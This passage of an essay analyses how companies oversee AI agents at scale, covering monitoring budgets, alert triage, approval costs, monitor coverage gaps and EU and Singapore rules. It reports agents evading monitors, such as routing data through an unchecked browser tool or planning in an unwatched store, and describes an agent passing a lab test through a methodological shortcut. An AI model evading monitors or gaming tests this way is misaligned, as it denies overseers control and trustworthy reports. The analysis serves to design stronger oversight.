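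Srikumar and Nguyen mainly advise companies to base the amount of monitoring on risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications, but they think companies now decide by engineering budget. The advice is sound if a company knows where its risks are. But the Medicare case began as an ordinary research task, and a company might well have given it the lightest monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions depend on people being able to predict the failures. Restrictions still reduce the number of actions that could have serious consequences, and so the number that need close monitoring.

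### Reaction time

An overseer can usually tell a change from noise only after several events, which can take weeks on a daily chart if the change is small. Charting every few minutes helps catch large changes sooner, but agents still act faster than that. Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch without human intervention, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so each point on an hourly chart covers about 80 such stretches by one agent.

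The harm that agents do before someone stops them is roughly

harm = harm per minute × (minutes to accumulate evidence + minutes to notice and decide + minutes to stop the agents)

Suppose faulty agents send two customer records a minute to the wrong people, and an alert goes off after ten records, or five minutes. If a person needs 15 minutes to read the alert and decide what to do, and another five to stop the agents, 50 records will have gone out. A better alert or a quicker reader could reduce that number. But if an agent deletes a database with one command, the harm is complete before the deletion appears on the chart, and reacting faster cannot undo it.

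Real cases fall between these extremes. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A quicker alert could have shortened the exposure, but it could not have recovered data that someone had already copied. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert, and even in that time the illustrative company's agents would take about 208,000 actions.

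*You can’t debug what you can’t see* (2026), a post from the open-source software organisation Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes a team whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day. Software checks each completed session for loops, high cost and tool errors, and people review only the sessions it flags. This saves a lot of reading, but people learn of a harmful session only after it has ended.

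Software that blocks an action before it happens, as auto mode does, can react in time. A person can learn of the block later, so her speed matters less. But this protection comes from an automated judgment about a single action, not from an aggregate statistic. False alarms also interrupt work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the software would block 10,000 harmless actions a day at the illustrative company.

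Waiting for people also slows agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's interactive Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input. Replacing approvals with aggregate oversight would remove some of this waiting, but agents also wait for instructions and decisions, which statistics can't supply. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does no harm, so the 80% is better evidence of lost speed than of poor oversight.

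### Understanding

The illustrative company allows 15 minutes per alert, but a reviewer may need much longer to understand one. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank, an alert might concern an agent that treated a client differently from others. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated, which takes knowledge of lending as well as practice with alerts. Uetz and colleagues assume every alert takes the same time to review and admit this may be too simple.

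Better selection reduces how many actions people must read, but they still have to recognise the violations. With Hodoscope, reviewers reached the first violation after reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than they would have in random order.

The overseer also has to know what her dashboard leaves out. The checks in the CNCF post would flag a session that got stuck in a loop or cost too much, but a quick, cheap session in which an agent emailed a confidential file would pass all of them. An overseer who saw only a green dashboard might conclude that the agent had behaved well.

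In Anthropic's comparison of code, Wilmers and colleagues used later deletions, removals linked to bugs and reversed changes to check whether code written by AI was worse than code written by people. They found no significant difference, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. These statistics are useful where nobody has 424 hours a week to read, and they do not rely on what an agent says about its own work. But a bug counts only once somebody has found it, so equal numbers of known bugs don't prove equal quality.

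Managing agents also takes attention. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of automated tasks. Financial Express reports that meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein puts the share in the infrastructure group at 29%.

This suggests that some of the attention people save by doing and reading less of the work goes into managing the agents that do it. It does not show how much, because the figure is a share of sessions rather than working hours, and because meta-work also includes writing plans for groups of agents, which is not oversight. All the data comes from one company that sells the agents and uses them unusually heavily. A rising share could also be a good sign if staff were spending the extra sessions on better monitoring tools.

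Some of the burden comes from agents that don't distinguish between urgent and trivial requests. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older argument by Klein, Woods and colleagues that automated agents can work well with people only if they have a model of what those people know and intend. Without one, an agent can't tell when its question is worth an interruption. Alerts were meant to spare the overseer from reading every request, but she still has to open each one to find out whether it matters.

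### Letting AI triage the alerts

A natural way to reduce the human workload is to have another AI system read the alerts first. People at Anthropic already do something similar, with agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output. If a second judge reads the illustrative company's 10,009 alerts, passes on 90% of the real cases and dismisses 98% of the false alarms, people receive about 208 alerts a day, eight of them real. Reviewing those alerts takes 52 hours instead of 2,500.

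The combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the number of missed serious acts roughly doubles, from 1 to 1.9 a day. This loss is small compared with leaving 98% of the alerts unread. Under the same assumptions about staff and readers as before, the company would catch about 62% of serious acts instead of 1.4%. A company that can't review all its alerts is therefore better off with a triage system of this quality.

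But it has to trust that the triage system is this good. The 98% dismissal rate applies to harmless actions that the first judge has already wrongly flagged, so they are harder than average to classify. If both judges are similar language models, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes and dismiss far fewer false alarms. The 90% rate for passing on real cases is even harder to check. If the triage system passed on only half of them, people would receive 204 or 205 alerts a day instead of 208. They would find fewer serious acts and might conclude that the agents had improved.

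Suppose reviewers also check 200 random dismissed alerts a day, which takes another 50 hours of work each day. They would find a wrongly dismissed case about once every 54 days, and in that time the triage system would have dismissed about 49 real cases. Planting known cases is much quicker. If the company plants 300 and the system passes all of them to reviewers, the company can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of cases like those. The test doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, and the system may recognise planted cases as tests.

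The triage system also needs the right information and must judge the agent independently. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about in the Hugging Face transcripts. A triage system that does this might accept an innocent explanation and dismiss the alert. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations, which guards against this but can remove the context that would show that an action is harmless.

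Security teams have begun to use language models for the same job, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is about how the models' investigations fail. Uetz and colleagues suggest their own scores as a baseline for such systems, because the scores take little computation, need no training data and make it possible to see why an alert ranked where it did. If a language model finds no more real cases among the first 200 alerts than this simple ranking, the company has little reason to trust it to dismiss the rest.

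## Which actions still need individual review, and does the law accept less?

Triage helps people choose among alerts about what agents have already done. Some actions, such as sending a payment, need approval beforehand because nobody can reliably undo them. None of the writers discussed below thinks people should approve every action, but they disagree about which actions need approval and whether statistics are adequate oversight for the rest.

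### When approval is worth its cost

Approving an action in advance makes sense if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × cost of letting it through > cost of the review

Suppose, again using invented figures for the illustrative company, that one routine file edit in 10,000 needs a $5 repair and that a reviewer would notice half of the bad edits. Requiring approval would then prevent an average of $0.00025 of damage per edit, while 30 seconds of the reviewer's time at $60 an hour would cost $0.50. If all ten million daily actions were like this, approving them would cost $5 million a day and save $2,500. By contrast, if one payment in 500 is wrong and loses $50,000, and the reviewer notices 80% of the wrong ones, a five-minute review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $80.

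The result for edits hardly depends on the exact figures. Even if errors were 100 times as common, approval would still cost 20 times what it saved. But for actions that almost never go wrong and do enormous damage when they do, the company may not know even roughly how often they go wrong, so it is safer to decide whether to require approval by the size of the possible loss.

Wei You Pan, of the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should keep human judgment for a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, but not necessarily for an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions. The article cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Whether that money was wasted depends on how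 many mistakes the reviewers caught, which the figure doesn't show. Pan accepts that the industry still needs such evidence, and that a bank may have to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

### Objections to relying on statistics

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that companies should monitor agents as they act. Automated systems would flag anomalies and either halt the agent or call in a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what its design allows it to do (its "affordances"). An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow. The paper's first author, Srikumar, also co-wrote the article on monitoring costs discussed earlier.

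This is a good argument against relying on a daily chart, but it doesn't mean people need to read more. Software that can block an action, as auto mode does, would do most of the checking. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly calibrated checks may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell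 within the test's tolerance and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

A chart of passed tasks would have counted this shortcut as a success. Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. An agent that uses only the third fly gets the correct average of 10, but one that uses only the first gets 8. Running the task on many videos would expose the shortcut, because the chosen fly's speed would not always match the average. That helps someone evaluating an agent, but a scientist with one experiment to analyse needs to know whether the agent used the right method this time.

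Passi and Singh say people can oversee agents by auditing a run after it ends, monitoring it in real time, or setting its permissions and instructions beforehand. All three require knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, control over how it works, and timely intervention. They argue that developers concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, although a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Similarly, a dashboard is not enough if the overseer sees a rate rise but doesn't know which violations the judge tends to miss, or lacks the authority to stop the agents.

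Raw logs are too long to be much of a solution. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 29 minutes. Passi and Singh want developers to show people the few cues that matter, such as a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in alternation if the fly is walking. The plot is in effect a small aggregate statistic, since it condenses many measurements into a pattern that an expert can check at a glance. But it would still look plausible if the agent confused a programming language that numbers video frames from zero with one that numbers them from one, which would shift every label by a frame.

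The fieldwork is better evidence for auditing than for real-time monitoring, because the laboratory's team examines runs after they finish instead of watching the agents continuously. The vignettes also come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't say how often such failures occurred. They concede that agents would lose much of their practical value if users had to review every action.

### Does 99% coverage fail?

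McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, objects more generally that observing an agent is not the same as controlling it. A monitor has access only to what the agent's software exposes, and it cannot prevent an action unless it has the power to block it. In his example, a company checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent gets the data from a database, writes it into a web address and opens that address with its browsing tool, which the company does not check.

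If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, McCann puts the chance that at least one of n independent actions goes uncovered at

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a monitor misses 1% of actions, and each action has the same independent chance of being missed, 63% of 100-action trajectories and 99.996% of 1,000-action trajectories will contain at least one uncovered action. But real gaps tend to occur in particular tools. If one trajectory in 50 uses an unmonitored browser for half of its actions, the monitor still misses 1% of all actions, but only 2% of trajectories contain an uncovered one. Clustering reduces the number of trajectories with a gap, but at ten million actions a day, 100,000 still go uncovered.

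The formula also gives every uncovered action the same weight, whether the agent looks up the weather or leaks a database. In the earlier example, ten of the ten million daily actions were serious. If these were spread evenly, about one every ten days would fall in the gap. The company's judge, which misses one serious act in ten, would miss about one a day among the actions it reviews. Improving the judge would then matter more than closing the gap.

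But serious acts may not be spread evenly. An agent that cannot send data by email and tries the browser instead is moving towards the routes the monitor misses, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did much of their planning in a software store where nobody was looking for messages. If half of the serious acts took an unmonitored route, the monitor would miss five a day. The 63% is therefore a poor measure of danger. The company needs to know which routes its monitor misses and what an agent could do through them.

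McCann proposes a different design, in which an agent's code can only request an action. Every request goes through a single gate, which checks whether the agent has permission and then performs the action or refuses. He supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. But the theorem doesn't rule out a useful judge with known error rates, and McCann himself accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses.

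McCann also acknowledges that the gate would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If the policy allows an agent to delete branches, the gate won't stop it from deleting the wrong ones. Most existing agent software would need rebuilding to work this way. McCann works at Mashin, Inc., which publishes the formal proofs behind the design, so he has a stake in the comparison.

### A combined scheme

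A gate is still valuable, because it can hold certain actions until a person approves them. The illustrative company could combine that with aggregate oversight of everything else. It begins by sorting its ten million daily actions:

| Kind of action | Per day | Can staff undo it? | Harm if wrong | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, permanent deletions, disclosures to outsiders | 1,000 | No | High | Approval beforehand |
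| Changes to live servers and permissions | 200,000 | Usually, at some cost | Moderate | Automated blocking, alerts, 500 sampled a day |
| File edits, searches, test runs | 9,799,000 | Yes | Low | Alerts, 500 sampled a day |

The size of the first group depends partly on how the company designs its systems. Partnership on AI lists sent messages and deleted data as irreversible, but the company can hold each email for ten minutes before sending it and keep deleted files for 30 days. The 1,000 actions are those that remain after such changes. The company also has to consider what agents read. When an agent opens restricted files, as one did on the Medicare portal, nobody can undo the disclosure, even if the agent changes nothing.

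Fixed rules about tools and permissions should sort the actions. If a language model sorted them and wrongly placed 0.1% of reversible actions in the first group, people would get about 10,000 unnecessary requests a day, ten times the number of necessary ones. The rules also need to cover combinations of actions. For example, once an agent has read client data, any request it makes to an outside website could count as irreversible, which would block the route in McCann's example.

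Next, people approve or refuse the 1,000 irreversible actions. At five minutes each, this takes 83 hours a day, about the same as the sampling and alerts described earlier. Together, that is about 167 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 21 people. If all 21 share the approvals, each decides about 48 a day. Sharing them is worthwhile because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as they went through more prompts.

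An automated check should also examine each request before a person sees it. Suppose the check misses 11% of bad requests, as auto mode did with the commands planted in that experiment, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers miss 20%, 2.2% of bad requests will get through. If reviewers miss 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, 9.5% will get through. The company can plant known bad requests to find out which figure is closer.

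Reviewers then read a random sample of the remaining actions. If they drew 1,000 from the whole pool, only about 20 would be server changes, and finding no violations in those 20 would let them rule out only violation rates above about 14%. If they instead drew 500 server changes and 500 other actions and found no violations, they could rule out rates above 0.6% for both groups.

The overseer charts alerts and sampled violations separately for each group, and splits them further by model version and client where there are enough cases. Before the scheme starts, the company decides what each reading will lead to:

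| Reading | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 83 alerts about server changes in a day, when 60 is usual | Investigation: compare versions and clients, and read cases from the group that rose most | Overseer on duty |
| Eight or more violations among 500 sampled server changes, when two or three are usual | Restriction: return server work to the previous model version | Overseer on duty |
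| One irreversible action without a recorded approval | Stop: halt every agent with the same permission | Anyone on the oversight team |

The first limit is three standard deviations above the average, assuming that alerts are independent. The second limit would give a false alarm about once every eight months if the usual violation rate is 0.5%. If the rate rose to 2%, violations would have a 78% chance of reaching the second limit on the first day. The company must be able to carry out the restriction. Having people approve all 200,000 server changes would take nearly 17,000 hours a day, so the overseer moves the work to the old version instead.

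The third reading needs no baseline, because even one case is unacceptable. To find such cases, the company should compare its approvals with records that the agents can't edit, such as bank statements. Junior staff should be able to order the stop, because a mistaken stop is cheap. If the agents cost $50,000 a day to run, stopping them for an hour wastes about $2,100, plus the cost of delayed work, while a single wrong payment loses $50,000. Restarting can require a more senior person.

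Passi and Singh likewise advise organisations to define incidents in advance and to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or inspect its records. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase says it is adopting similar controls for agents, including circuit breakers, human override and escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions.

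The scheme still can't guarantee that people will see a serious act in the two reversible groups, so the company's safety depends on sorting its actions correctly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, education and justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. These duties probably would not apply to the illustrative company's coding agents, but they probably would apply to an agent that screens job applications.

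The Act has separate articles on logs, on human oversight, and on monitoring after a system goes on sale. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Audit log |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system while it is in use | A person on the loop who can reach individual cases |
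| 72 | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Aggregate oversight |

Article 72 comes closest to describing aggregate oversight. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, it requires providers to gather data "actively and systematically", in proportion to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is to let providers improve their systems and correct problems in time.

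But good logs and charts do not remove the duty of human oversight in Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* directs that oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that record keeping is one of those requirements. Article 72 is a separate duty in a different chapter.

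Article 14 doesn't specify whether people may oversee a system mainly through statistics. They must be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies, which a control chart can help them do. They must also be able to stop the system safely and to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", so a dashboard without access to individual cases would not be enough.

Suppose an agent screens 5,000 job applications a day and rejects 4,000. A recruiter charts rejection rates by group, reads 50 random rejections, and can reopen any case or stop the agent. She has the powers the article lists, but about 99% of the rejections go unread. The article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but does not specify how many errors they must catch, how quickly, or whether a sample is enough. It does require measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and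 context of use, so greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight. It does not list high volume or cost as reasons for less.

The Act clearly requires individual review for remote biometric identification. When a system matches a person to an identity, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The two people may include the system's operator, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Verifying 1,000 matches a day, with each person spending five minutes per match, would take about 167 hours of staff time, and the deployer could not use statistics instead. Since lawmakers wrote this rule for biometric identification alone, it seems reasonable to infer that Article 14 does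 not require a person to check every output of other systems, though this reading is not settled.

Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 14 functional and relatively non-prescriptive. They object that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. A stop button requires someone to foresee what should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They also find the deployer's duties too limited. A deployer must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it when certain risks arise. They conclude that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers specify. That conclusion may be too strong, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Gardhouse and colleagues say only that this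 duty does not "clearly" extend to complex oversight mechanisms.

Guidance from 2026 does not settle these questions. On 19 May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation until 23 June. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, explain that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply will follow. Under the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Gardhouse and colleagues report that technical standards for high-risk systems are expected in the last quarter of 2026.

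The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery.

### Singapore's approach to finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, bases the amount of oversight more explicitly on risk. In draft guidelines from November 2025, it proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Controls, including human oversight and monitoring, should then be "proportionate to the assessed risk materiality of AI usage".

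The regulator's final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, set out what it expects of all financial institutions. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives examples. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter scrutiny and stronger controls. A bank could reasonably read this as permission to oversee its meeting summaries through occasional samples. The examples don't require a person to approve every loan decision, but a bank would find it harder to justify relying on aggregate statistics for those.

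In July 2026, the regulator, together with banks and technology companies, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that leans towards checking agents' individual actions. Its premise is that agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Charltons Quantum describes its solution as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The framework also defines how human oversight is activated, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. This approach is closer to McCann's gate than to a dashboard, though the white paper is an industry proposal and not a regulation.

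According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, institutions should meet the first part of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The regulator plans to consult them in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.
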